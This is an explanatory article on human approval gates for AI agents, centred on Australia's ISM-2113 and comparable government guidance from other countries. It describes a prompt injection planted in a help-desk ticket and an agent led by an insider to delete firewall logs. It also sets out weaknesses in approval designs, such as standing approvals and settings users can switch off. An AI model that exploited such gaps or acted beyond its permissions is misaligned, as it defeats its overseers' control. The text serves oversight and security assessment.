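# Human approval gates for AI agents in government security manuals

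## AI agents, security manuals and approval gates

An approval gate holds an AI system's proposed action until an authorised person approves it, and blocks the action otherwise. Some government security manuals now call for such gates. The clearest example is control ISM-2113 in Australia's *Information Security Manual* (ISM), which calls for human approval before sensitive or high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, writes the manual.

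Suppose a government department uses an AI system on its IT help desk. A contractor lodges a ticket because a database tool will not install on her laptop, and a help-desk officer passes the ticket to the system. The system looks up her account, finds that the installer needs higher rights than she has, and proposes giving her account administrator rights. Software between the AI system and the staff directory holds the request and shows it to a team leader, together with the ticket. The team leader can approve or refuse it. She may well refuse, because an administrator can switch off security software and create further accounts, and the officer could install the tool himself in five minutes. If neither she nor anyone else answers, the request lapses and the contractor's account stays as it was.

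The system on this help desk is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. It takes each action through a tool call, which is a single request to a piece of software to do something, such as send an email, delete a file or, here, change an account's rights. The model inside the agent writes the request and other software carries it out, so a gate can be placed between the two steps. The department has placed this change behind an approval gate, which makes it a gated action, and the team leader is its approver.

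A permission is a rule about what an account may do, and it applies to every case until somebody changes it. The agent uses either its own account or the officer's, and the staff directory accepts its request only if that account has permission to change other people's rights. The team leader's approval, by contrast, covers a single change to one account.

Tickets also come from people the department does not control. Prompt injection is text in a prompt, document, email or web page that an AI model wrongly follows as an instruction. A claim hidden in the ticket that the security team has already agreed to administrator rights could lead to the proposal described above.

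An approval gate is one form of human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person takes part in a decision before it has effect. *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, uses the term more narrowly to mean that the user or another person approves an agent's action before the agent takes it. Other tools, even a separate audit agent, may assist, provided that a person makes the final decision. In the wider sense, an official who reads an AI-written comparison of suppliers before choosing one is also in the loop, although no software is holding back an action until the official approves it.

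### Other ways to restrain the same request

The department could have handled the administrator request in at least four other ways, and an assessor will see all of them loosely called "human oversight" or "guardrails".

The department could ban the action outright, so that the agent has no means of creating administrators and every ticket requesting one goes straight to a person. A ban needs no approver, so there is no risk of approval fatigue. It suits actions that nobody would ever approve. If an action is sometimes right, however, a ban means the department loses the agent's help in those cases.

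The department could narrow the agent's permissions. Least privilege means giving a user or agent only the access its task needs, and two controls listed in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) apply it to agents. ISM-2156 restricts an agent to the minimum set of tools, functions and permissions for its purpose. ISM-2157 limits each tool to the access rights of the person who invoked the agent and to a separate authorisation for the agent's task, whichever is narrower. If the contractor had asked the agent directly, the call would have failed without involving an approver, because her account could not create an administrator. The officer's account can, so if the agent's task includes account changes, the call is within both limits and the approval gate is needed. If a department leaves permissions wide and relies on the gate, its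 approvers have to catch calls that a configuration setting would have blocked.

An alert sent after an agent acts is weaker protection than an approval gate. Once alerted that the agent has made the contractor an administrator, the security team can reverse the change and investigate. It will need good records to do this, and ISM-2159 calls for central logging of every tool call an agent makes. But until the team reverses the change, the contractor, or whoever has taken over her account, has administrator access. Other actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be reversed at all.

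Live monitoring with a stop button is the measure most easily mistaken for an approval gate, since both put a person at a screen. This is human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If that person does nothing, the contractor becomes an administrator under monitoring but not under a gate. A watcher may have time to stop an agent that is deleting ten thousand files one after another, but a single change of rights is complete before anyone could press the button.

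These measures can be combined, and ASD recommends several of them together in the September 2026 edition. Under ISM-2158, a new control that protects the gate itself, organisations should treat external content that an agent retrieves as untrusted data and prevent it from overriding, among other things, "human approval requirements". The line in the contractor's ticket about the security team's agreement is an example of such content.

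### What the ISM is

A government security manual is a catalogue of protective measures that a state's security agency publishes for the people who run computer systems. Unlike general guidance, it lists each measure as a numbered security control, short enough that an assessor can check whether a given system has it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote the ISM for chief information security officers, chief information officers, cyber security professionals and managers of IT and operational technology, according to the manual's introductory part, *Information security manual Using the cyber security framework* (2026). The next part gives broad principles in six groups (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The guidelines follow, discussing the risks and setting out the controls for topics such as system hardening and software development. ISM-2113 is in the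 guidelines for system hardening, under artificial intelligence applications.

Every control carries a number, a revision number, the date of its last update and a set of applicability markings. The markings show which systems the control is meant for:

| Marking | Systems |
|---|---|
| NC | Non-classified systems, whether or not a government runs them |
| OS | OFFICIAL: Sensitive systems |
| P | PROTECTED systems |
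| S | SECRET systems |
| TS | TOP SECRET systems |

A control may carry some or all of the five markings. The department in the example would look up its help-desk system's classification and then work through the controls marked with the matching letters. ASD cautions that the controls are a baseline and not an exhaustive list for any particular system, so the department still has to do its own risk analysis.

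New editions appear every March, June, September and December, each with a list of changes. AI has accounted for more of these changes over the past year. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) included a control on having a usage policy for general-purpose AI. Its *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026) introduced a principle, GOV-08, making the board or executive committee accountable for AI that is "secure, controllable, human-supervised" and used ethically. The June edition added ISM-2113. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* (2026), a trade-press review of that edition, described a shift from treating AI only as something to secure to also treating it as a participant in software development and a means of defence. The September edition added 44 controls, seven of them about AI agents, and reworded ISM-2113.

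That rewording shows why revision numbers matter in practice. A control keeps its number when ASD amends it, so a contract or security plan that cites "ISM-2113" without an edition doesn't make clear which text the parties meant.

Security manuals began covering AI agents in 2025 and 2026 because AI systems that had mostly produced text for people to read were getting accounts, tools and permissions. A wrong output could therefore change a live system before anyone had looked at it. Several countries shared this concern, and in May 2026 cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agents carefully.

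### Whether a government body has to follow it

The Australian Signals Directorate describes the ISM as "considered advice", given under the Intelligence Services Act 2001, and states that an organisation is legally obliged to comply only where a statute or a lawful direction requires it.

Much of the Australian government is under a ministerial direction, but it names a different document, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). On 1 November 2024 the Minister for Home Affairs, Tony Burke, directed the heads of "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", roughly the departments and most agencies, to comply with the PSPF. The Department of Home Affairs' *Security of government business* contains the text of the direction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) counts 102 such entities among 194 Australian government bodies at 30 June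 2025. The others are corporate entities and government-owned companies, for which the PSPF is only "better practice", according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Entities that must follow the PSPF*. State agencies apply it to the Commonwealth's classified information under agreements between governments.

The PSPF also refers back to the ISM in several ways. The law firm Mallesons, in *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), places the ISM among the technical manuals below the framework's requirements. Under requirement 0098 of the 2025 release, entities must develop and maintain a cyber security strategy in accordance with the ISM. More relevant to agents, the same release applies the authorisation process for technology systems to AI technologies, whether the entity or another party hosts them. Under requirement 0086, an authorising officer must accept a system's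 residual security risks before the system handles any government information.

An earlier edition of the framework, which the Australian National Audit Office quoted in an audit, stated that the decision to authorise a system "must" be based on the ISM's six-step approach. The steps are to define the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Policy update* on that earlier policy added that entities need to consider all of the ISM's security controls, which is a weaker requirement than implementing them all. Under the ISM's process, an organisation selects and tailors controls, records them in an annex to the system security plan, and has the authorising officer approve the selection.

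So the help-desk department cannot ignore ISM-2113. It can conclude that the control does not apply or that another measure serves the same purpose, but it should record that conclusion in the annex, and a senior officer is accountable for it. GOV-08 may have a stronger basis in policy than ISM-2113. ASD's report to Parliament on the government's cyber security describes the relevant PSPF policy as covering effective implementation of the ISM's *principles*, and GOV-08, on human supervision of AI, is now one of them.

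Anyone relying on particular requirement numbers should check them against the current release, which the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026) says was issued on 1 July 2026. The status of the surrounding documents also needs checking. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026) reported that a May 2026 PSPF advisory on frontier AI, which pointed agencies to the ISM, was mandatory, but the Department of Home Affairs lists it as "official whole-of-government advice".

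Private suppliers come under these rules mostly by contract. A company that runs the help desk for the department or sells it the agent must apply ISM controls where its contract or deed requires them. Mallesons noted that tenders across government increasingly set the ISM as a minimum standard.

Government entities can fail to meet a binding rule for years. Since July 2022 the PSPF has required non-corporate entities to reach the second maturity level of the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate's set of basic protections such as patching and backups. The Directorate reported that only 22 per cent of entities had reached that level across all eight in 2025, though that figure includes corporate bodies, for which the level is not compulsory. Compliance is unlikely to be higher for a control that requires new software and people's time unless somebody checks.

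### What an IRAP assessment is

Assessors in the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) do much of that checking. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) endorses these security professionals, from the private sector and elsewhere, to assess systems independently, and they are neither its employees nor its contractors. The June 2026 update of ASD's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020) requires them to be Australian citizens with a security clearance, recognised qualifications, at least five years' relevant experience and a pass in the program's own training course. They may not assess a system they helped to design, even if they only drafted its documentation.

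An assessment has four stages. The assessor plans the work, agrees with the organisation on what is in scope, tests the controls against the ISM, and writes a report with a matrix covering each applicable control. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Consumer Guide* (2025) sets the labels for that matrix. "Effective" means that the organisation meets the control's objective, "ineffective" that it does not, and "alternate control" that it meets the objective by another route. The other labels are "not applicable", "not assessed" and "no visibility", which means that the assessor could not see enough of how the organisation had implemented the control. An agent whose approval step runs inside a vendor's closed product could easily be labelled "no visibility" for that control.

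An IRAP assessment does not produce a certificate, and the guide forbids providers to state or imply that IRAP or ASD has certified or approved their service. The assessor does not recommend whether to authorise the system. The authorising officer, usually the organisation's chief information security officer, decides that and may also allow the system to run with restrictions or an expiry date. For TOP SECRET systems, ASD supplies the assessors, and its Director-General or a delegate is the authorising officer.

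Whether the help-desk department needs an IRAP assessor depends on where its agent runs. For a system up to SECRET on its own premises, the department may use an in-house assessor, who doesn't have to hold set qualifications or be independent. Outsourced and cloud services up to SECRET must have an IRAP assessment before they handle government data. Most departments buying an agent as a cloud service will therefore receive somebody else's IRAP report and have to judge what it covers.

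Such a report is likely to have two gaps. First, it may predate the control. The guide cites a PSPF requirement that a cloud provider have been assessed within the previous 24 months, against the ISM edition current at the time. A provider assessed in May 2026 could meet that requirement until May 2028 with a report that contains no finding on ISM-2113, because the control did not exist until June 2026. Second, the report may cover only part of the system. The data centre operator, the software vendor and the department that configures the software are each responsible for their own part, and each part may be assessed separately. A vendor's report may establish that the product can hold an action for approval, but the assessment of the department's part has to establish whether the department has switched that function on for administrator rights and who receives the requests.

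## What the Australian control says and how its wording changed

ISM-2113 has had at least two wordings. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published the first on 9 June 2026 and replaced it in September. ASD released another edition of the manual on 3 December 2026, so anyone applying the control can check the line above it in that edition before relying on the September text. "Revision: 1; Updated: Sep-26" means the September wording still stands, and a higher revision number means ASD has changed it again.

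The September wording is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026), and the June wording is in the previous edition of the same guidelines. Each is a single sentence, built from these parts:

| Part of the sentence | June 2026 (revision 0) | September 2026 (revision 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the control covers | "AI applications" | "AI applications" |
| Where the rule has to be | "configured to" | "configured to" |
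| What has to happen | "flag" for "human approval" | "require human approval" |
| Which actions | "organisationally defined risky actions" | "sensitive or high-impact actions" |
| When | "prior to their execution" | "before executing" |

The Australian Signals Directorate listed the new wording among its September changes but gave no reason for it, so readers have to infer its effect from the text.

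### The words ASD kept

ASD kept the broad term "AI applications" in ISM-2113, although it used narrower terms elsewhere in the same edition. Its new controls on identity and registration (ISM-2133 to ISM-2135) refer to "AI agents", and those on tools, untrusted content and logging (ISM-2156 to ISM-2159) refer to "agentic AI applications". ISM-2113 therefore also covers software that few people would call an agent. For example, a grants office might have a model that scores claims for signs of fraud and an ordinary script that freezes the payment whenever the score is above 0.9. Although the model chooses no tools, the application as a whole takes an action. If freezing a payment counts as high-impact, a person has to approve it first. A chatbot that can only return text to its user takes no action that would need approval.

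"Configured" means the rule must be in the application's settings. A staff policy telling help-desk officers to check the agent's proposals would not meet either version, because the application would go ahead whether or not anyone had checked.

In June, an organisation could have argued that it was enough to instruct the agent in its prompt to ask before changing anyone's rights, since the prompt is arguably part of the configuration. That argument is difficult to maintain under the September wording, because a model can fail to follow its instructions, or follow contrary ones from a prompt injection, and then act without approval.

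### From "flag" to "require"

The June sentence was ambiguous because "prior to their execution" could apply to the flagging or to the approval. Suppose the help-desk agent posts a notice in the team leader's queue that it is about to make the contractor an administrator, waits two minutes, and goes ahead unless she objects. The agent has flagged the action for approval before executing it, so a generous assessor could have passed this design under the June wording. It fails under the September wording because the agent acts without anyone's approval.

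The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) may well have meant approval all along, but its June explanation did not make this clear. ASD warned only that risky actions "without human oversight" could lead to unintended incidents, and a two-minute period for objections is also a form of oversight.

### Who decides which actions count

The June control applied to whatever actions the organisation had defined as risky. Under a literal reading, an organisation that had defined none could pass, because its application had nothing to flag. Under the September wording, that organisation fails unless its application has no way to take a sensitive or high-impact action.

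A list that is too short is probably a more common problem than an empty one. If the department had listed only the deletion of databases, the help-desk agent could have created administrators without approval and still complied with the June wording. That would not comply with the September wording, because changing privileges is ASD's first example of an action that needs approval.

The June loophole was narrower in practice than the wording suggested, because the assessor or the authorising officer, who approves the selection of controls, could have objected to an empty list. The September wording gives them a stronger basis for objecting.

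ASD also replaced "risky" with "sensitive or high-impact". Risk usually combines how likely something is to go wrong with how bad the result would be, so an agent that pays suppliers and makes one mistake in ten thousand payments might count as low-risk. But a payment of four million dollars is high-impact however rarely the agent makes mistakes, so a good track record is now a weak argument for skipping human approval. The new wording also covers sensitive actions that are not high-impact, such as sending one person's medical record to another agency, which may have little effect on the organisation.

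Revision 1 can also be less strict. If the department had put closing a ticket on its list because staff complained that the agent closed unresolved tickets, an agent that closed tickets without asking would fail the June control. It would probably pass the September one, since few people would call closing a ticket sensitive or high-impact.

The change also makes the control harder to assess. Under the June wording, an assessor could trigger each action on the organisation's list and check whether the application asked for approval. Under revision 1, the assessor also has to judge whether the list is right, and ASD doesn't define "sensitive" or "high-impact". Two competent assessors could disagree about whether an email to forty staff is either. Organisations still need a list or some other rule to determine which actions the software holds, but the list is now evidence of how the organisation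 interpreted the control, and an assessor can judge it inadequate.

### The explanatory text

In June the explanatory paragraph above ISM-2113 had one sentence on approval. By September the Australian Signals Directorate had expanded it considerably. It now gives five kinds of action as examples of what is sensitive or high-impact:

- changing privileges
- disabling security controls
- initiating financial commitments
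- transferring data outside the system boundary
- anything "otherwise irreversible".

These are examples, so an action outside all five can still need approval. One of them, transfers outside the system, also depends on where the organisation draws the system's boundary. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), an organisation determines this boundary itself before it selects any controls. A department that draws the boundary around its whole network will have fewer transfers outside it than a department that draws it around a single server. So although ASD has removed "organisationally defined" from the control, organisations keep some of that discretion because they set the boundary.

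The paragraph also lists what the application should show "human users" in these cases: the proposed action, its target, the data being disclosed and the expected consequences. For the help-desk request, the application would show the grant of administrator rights, the contractor's account, the fact that no data leaves the system, and her resulting ability to switch off security software and create more accounts.

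The last addition concerns dual approval, which requires two different people to approve the same action. ASD says organisations should consider it for "exceptionally consequential actions" but gives no examples of these. An organisation that considers dual approval and decides against it has followed the advice, though it would be wise to record its reasons.

None of this is in the numbered control, and the explanatory paragraph has no line of its own in an IRAP assessor's matrix. If an approval screen has only the question "Allow this action?" and two buttons, the assessor could still mark ISM-2113 "effective" because the application does require human approval, even though the screen shows none of the four items. Criticism of the screen would belong in the part of the assessment report on the system's weaknesses and recommended fixes.

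The paragraph still helps to interpret the control because it is the only place in the guidelines where ASD illustrates what "sensitive or high-impact" means. An organisation that lets an agent change privileges without approval would need a strong justification.

A supplier that has agreed to implement "applicable ISM controls" could reasonably argue that the four items are not a control, so a department that wants them shown on the screen should write them into the contract.

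Revision numbers apply only to the controls, so they don't show changes to the explanatory text. The Australian Signals Directorate's list of September changes includes the rewording of ISM-2113 but omits the five kinds of action, the four items and dual approval. Anyone who updates a security plan from that list alone will miss them, so it is safer to compare the two editions of the guidelines.

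### Where the control sits and which systems it covers

ASD put ISM-2113 under user application hardening, a section on programs "typically installed on workstations". The section covers AI applications alongside email clients, office suites, PDF readers, security products and web browsers. That placement suits an assistant on an officer's laptop better than an agent that runs on a server with nobody logged in. ASD covers server applications in a separate section of the same guidelines, and refers readers to its procurement and outsourcing guidelines for more on cloud versions of user applications. A vendor might therefore argue that the control doesn't apply to its server-based agent.

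That argument is weak, because the sentence covers "AI applications" without limiting where they run, and an unapproved payment does the same damage from a server as from a laptop. An organisation that accepts the vendor's reading should at least record it and get the authorising officer's agreement. Either way, a team deploying an agent also has to read the guidelines for system access and for software development, where ASD placed the September controls on agents.

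The same section has controls to prevent people from changing the security settings of email clients, office suites, PDF applications, security products and browsers, but it has no such control for AI applications. An officer tired of approval requests might therefore find a setting to turn them off, and nothing under the AI heading forbids leaving that setting open to her. But a more general control, ISM-1915, calls for organisations to develop, implement and maintain approved configurations for user applications. An organisation can close this gap by making approval part of that configuration and locking the setting.

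ASD opened a related gap in September when it changed "users" to "human users" in more than thirty controls. One of them is ISM-1825, under which human users cannot change the settings of security products. Taken literally, the control no longer covers an AI agent whose account can change those settings. This makes approval for actions that disable security controls more important.

ISM-2113 carries all five applicability markings, from non-classified to TOP SECRET, and has the same wording for each. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does vary other controls by classification. Its December 2025 changes note that a password used on its own must have at least 15 characters on systems up to PROTECTED and 17 on SECRET systems. A single wording makes sense for approval because the harm an agent can do often has little to do with classification. An agent with access to a council's payroll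 system can pay the wrong people even if the system holds nothing classified. A company that has adopted the ISM voluntarily should also consider the control.

The control is not part of the Essential Eight, so a government entity can reach its compulsory maturity level there without any approval gates.

### ISM-2112: a ban with no approval route

The control immediately above ISM-2113 works quite differently. Under ISM-2112, organisations disable the ability of AI applications that process classified data to "directly access external public data sources". ASD is concerned that a web search or a call to an outside cloud service could send out part of a classified prompt or response.

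The text has no exception for a search that somebody has approved. An analyst on a SECRET system cannot release her assistant's web query, even if she has read it and thinks it harmless. ASD does not explain why it chose a ban, but the case for one is fairly obvious. An innocent-looking combination of a place name and a date in a query can reveal a classified subject, and the analyst would have to notice this every time. If she misses it once, nobody can recall the query. However, the ban also stops the assistant from looking up current public information when the search would have been safe.

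The word "directly" presumably allows an organisation to copy public material onto the classified system through its normal import process and let the application search the copy. ASD does not describe this arrangement in the guidelines, so the authorising officer would have to be satisfied that no query leaves the system.

The scope of ISM-2112 is slightly unclear at its lower end. It refers to "classified data", but its markings begin at OFFICIAL: Sensitive, and elsewhere ASD writes of "sensitive or classified data" as though the two were different. The markings show which systems ASD had in mind, so a department with an OFFICIAL: Sensitive system should assume that the ban applies. The control does not carry the non-classified marking, so an AI application on a non-classified system may search the web, but it needs approval if the search would be a sensitive or high-impact transfer of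 data.

### How the AI controls built up

ASD arrived at approval gates gradually. These are the main AI measures in each edition from December 2025 to September 2026:

| Edition | Measures |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | ISM-2074 (usage policy for general-purpose AI); ISM-2084 and ISM-2085 (documentation, hiding exact confidence scores); ISM-2086 to ISM-2088 (integrity of models and training data); ISM-2089 to ISM-2091 (performance monitoring, limits on use); ISM-2092 and ISM-2093 (permissions); ISM-2094 (content filtering) |
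| March 2026 | GOV-08 (board accountability); ISM-2095 (unapproved agents); ISM-2103 (consent before training on an organisation's data) |
| June 2026 | ISM-2112 (external access); ISM-2113, revision 0 (approval); ISM-2114 (baselines of expected behaviour) |
| September 2026 | ISM-2113, revision 1; ISM-2133 to ISM-2135 (agent identities and register); ISM-2156 to ISM-2159 (agent tools, untrusted content and logging) |

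Until December 2025, the ISM had a control, ISM-1923, under which developers were to mitigate the ten main risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The Australian Signals Directorate withdrew that control in December and introduced its own set. Two of the new controls came under the heading "excessive agency", a category also on the OWASP list. It means, roughly, that an AI system can do more than it should. ISM-2092 covers enforcing fine-grained permissions for AI applications, and ISM-2093 covers using role-based access to keep them away from sensitive data.

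Neither control involves a person when the agent acts. If the help-desk agent's role included changing accounts, it could have complied with both controls and still made the contractor an administrator without asking anyone.

The March edition introduced human involvement but did not require people to approve individual actions. GOV-08, the principle on board accountability, does not specify what "human-supervised" AI involves. ISM-2095, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026), requires approval only of the agent itself. Staff who use their own phones or computers for OFFICIAL: Sensitive or PROTECTED work may not give an unapproved AI agent access. Once the organisation has approved an agent, this control does not limit what the agent does.

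ISM-2113 shifted approval from the agent itself to the agent's actions. In the June edition, ASD also referred readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it had issued with partner agencies a month earlier. The seven agent controls added in September support the approval gate with measures such as permission limits and logging.

The revision removed three words from the control, so organisations that built a gate to the June wording may now have to change the gate. ASD advises carrying out another assessment after modifying a security control and updating the package of documents the authorising officer relies on. That could mean a lot of work for a department that has already locked its list of actions into a vendor's product.

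### What the text leaves open

ASD does not specify who must give the approval. "Human approval" means that a second AI model cannot make the decision, but the officer who gave the agent the task, a manager or a contractor could. The explanatory text mentions only "human users", which most naturally means the person at the keyboard. On that reading, the help-desk officer could approve the change he had requested.

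Another September control, ISM-2126, requires staff to positively identify the requester before acting on a request to modify account details or move money. ASD wrote it to counter synthetic impersonation and does not discuss whether releasing an agent's action counts as acting on the request. It would be prudent for the team leader to assume that it does and check that the ticket really came from the contractor.

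The text also does not specify how long an approval lasts. A person might approve a single action, every similar action for the next hour, or all of them until further notice. Approval until further notice would defeat most of the control's purpose, but an organisation could still argue that a human had approved each action in advance. ASD does not address what happens if the details change after approval, for example if the agent swaps one account for another before it acts.

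Under the September wording, if an action requires approval and nobody answers the request, the application may not execute it. The gate therefore has to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the action when approval is missing, late or unreadable. ASD does not set a waiting time or specify whether an unanswered request lapses, goes to somebody else or stays in the queue.

Emergencies are another problem because ISM-2113 makes no exception for them. The omission may be deliberate, since ASD does make an explicit exception to application control, the measure that stops unapproved programs from running, for the "break glass" accounts that organisations keep for emergencies. IDM noted that the June edition increasingly treats AI as a capability for cyber defence, where speed is much of its appeal. An agent that detects an intruder at night may need to cut a server off from the network at once.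 If that is a high-impact action, the control calls for a person to approve it first, so the organisation must either keep an approver on call all night or ask its authorising officer to accept some other safeguard.

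## What other government documents require

ISM-2113 is rarely the only relevant document. Australian departments also have an addendum on agents from their government's digital agency, and a vendor that sells the same agent in Canada and Singapore will find different advice in each country. Most of these documents date from 2026. Several call for a person's approval before an agent acts, but they differ on which actions need it, and almost all are advisory. The security manuals of New Zealand and the United States have no control on the subject.

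### How binding each document is

The six-agency guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, has the widest reach. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued it in May 2026 with two US agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Its recommended practices have no control numbers or applicability markings, so the IRAP assessor's matrix has no line for it. But ASD also writes the ISM, so an authorising officer could reasonably ask why a department had departed from the guidance.

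The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital standards for the Australian Government, followed in June 2026 with its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum has numbered criteria under two headings, "Agencies must" and "Agencies should". DTA describes the whole addendum as "best practice guidance" but expects agencies that explore, develop or use agents to apply it, so it is unclear whether the "must" criteria are binding. The safest course is to treat them as compulsory and to record a reason for departing from any "should" criterion.

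Singapore has two documents, each from a different agency. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the broader one and is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents. It is a collection of best practices with company case studies. IMDA updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, updated it again on 5 June, and expects to keep revising it.

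The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) addresses security in *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum dated 17 June 2026 that extends CSA's 2024 guidelines and companion guide. The companion guide contains measures that system owners "may consider", so an organisation chooses among them. Because CSA announced the addendum as a text for public consultation, a contract that cites it should give its date.

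The Government of Canada's undated *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives federal departments practical direction rather than binding rules. Departments may still have binding duties under other rules, and the guide directs them to check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to their agent.

The UK government published its code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025, before most departments had AI agents. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, describes the code as voluntary and as the intended basis for a global standard, ETSI TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI. The UK's science and technology department commissioned the guide, and officials there and at the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. The guide gives examples of how to meet each provision, which an assessor can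 use to plan tests. It gives no method for verifying that an organisation has met the provisions, because standards bodies have a separate process for that.

### Which actions need approval

Of these documents, the Government of Canada's guide applies most broadly. It has designers include a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action "alters a system's state", for example when it sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records. The only exception is for actions that are both demonstrably low in expected impact and trivial for staff to reverse.

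Closing a help-desk ticket probably needs no approval under Australia's ISM-2113. In Canada, it is a change to a record, so the department starts from the assumption that somebody confirms it. The action is reversible, since reopening a ticket takes one click, but the department would still have to demonstrate low impact. That might be difficult if a contractor waits three days for help because the agent closed her ticket.

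The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set a higher threshold for approval in the six-agency guidance. They recommend preventing agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and they suggest checkpoints where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

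The six-agency guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact *outputs*, a word that does not appear in ISM-2113. Suppose an agent drafts a public warning about a contaminated water supply and a separate system automatically publishes it. Under the guidance, a person should approve the warning first, even though a vendor might say the agent took no action because it only wrote text.

The agencies recommend quarantining any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. They describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access to most of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the organisation loses evidence it would need to investigate. ASD's five examples of sensitive or high-impact actions do not include log deletion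 by name, though an assessor could classify it as "otherwise irreversible".

IMDA suggests requiring approval for atypical behaviour as well as for high-stakes and irreversible actions. An agent might, for instance, choose a delivery route twice as long as the median. A fixed list of actions would miss this because choosing a route is normally harmless. To catch it, the software has to compare each proposal with past ones, which is more work than checking the name of a tool. IMDA also suggests letting users add their own limits, such as on purchases above a certain amount.

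The UK code is much less specific. It calls on developers and operators to build in the means for human oversight, but it does not list actions that a person must approve. Sotiropoulos's guide lists excessive agency among the common threats and human oversight among the measures that could reduce misuse. Its four scenarios are a chatbot, a fraud-detection model, a large provider of language models and a small developer of open-access ones. None centres on an agent with tools, so a UK department with a help-desk agent has to work out for itself how the provisions apply to account changes.

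### Who gives the approval

Most of the documents are vague on this point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend assigning responsibility for errors, but they do not specify what role the approver should hold. They recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by both the agents and a person for high-stakes actions. A department could therefore have a second agent check each administrator request before the team leader sees it and still comply with both the guidance and ISM-2113, but it could not let that agent replace her.

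Under the Canadian guide, a named role owns the agent and is accountable for its outcomes, with a delegate for absences. If the owner leaves, the department pauses, reassigns or deactivates the agent unless someone else has explicitly taken over. The Government of Canada envisions accountable public servants "authorizing consequential actions", but the owner need not be the person who answers each approval request. DTA likewise has agencies make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, which is a different job from approving them beforehand. IMDA instead says that approvers should know enough about the subject to judge what the agent proposes.

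### Whether approval has to come first

The six-agency guidance recommends "prior human approval", and IMDA recommends approval before an agent carries out sensitive actions. If supervisors are unreachable, or an agent tries something new for which the organisation has no approval policy, the gate should fail closed, as ISM-2113 requires.

A person's approval can also come long before the action it covers. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, an engineer's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command. A command might therefore run months after an engineer approved it. As a safeguard, CodeBuddy asks for approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. This may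 be sensible for engineers who run the same harmless command all day, but it would be a poor model for administrator rights, where each request concerns a different person.

The Government of Canada's guide also puts confirmation before the action, but one of its case studies relies on detecting and reversing actions afterward. A triage agent is supposed only to draft replies, but some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system close tickets automatically. During a surge in requests, the agent triggers closures. The safeguards detect the problem at once, and employees reopen the affected cases. The guide presents this as a success, and for tickets it probably is, but detection and reversal would have done little if the agent had emailed a client's medical file to a stranger.

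#### Watching or approving: the two Australian documents

Australia's own documents are harder to reconcile. Criterion AGT.1.2, a "must" criterion in DTA's addendum, requires agencies to maintain oversight through "a human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop governance model". The addendum's introduction gives human on the loop as its example of human oversight.

On the help desk, a team leader who watches the agent's actions on a live screen and can stop it would satisfy that part of AGT.1.2, but not ISM-2113, which requires her to approve a change of rights before the agent makes it.

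A department can still comply with both AGT.1.2 and ISM-2113, because AGT.1.2 offers a choice and ISM-2113 applies only to some actions. It can require human approval for privilege changes and other sensitive or high-impact actions, and let the agent look up accounts and sort tickets while a person monitors it. It cannot cite AGT.1.2 as a reason to remove the approval gate. The addendum's introduction has a heading on complying with government legislation, policies and standards, and nothing in these criteria overrides the ISM.

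Other parts of the addendum come close to requiring approval. AGT.1.2 includes "human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions". Intervening after an irreversible action achieves very little, so this probably means that a person must be able to stop the action beforehand. But a stop button would also satisfy the wording, even if nobody pressed it in time.

AGT.3.6, a "should" criterion, covers decision points in an agent's workflow. DTA recommends building safeguards into the decision logic so that agents "cannot bypass approvals upon task completion", along with human reviews at each decision point. Preventing bypass is useful, but "upon task completion" suggests approving finished work, which is fine for a draft report but too late for a change to somebody's account. Under AGT.3.5, also a "should" criterion, agencies maintain approvals for an agent's use of high-impact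 tools. An agency could read that as approving the tool once, when it sets up the agent, and never reviewing individual tool calls. An agency may therefore follow all three criteria and still have no gate that meets ISM-2113.

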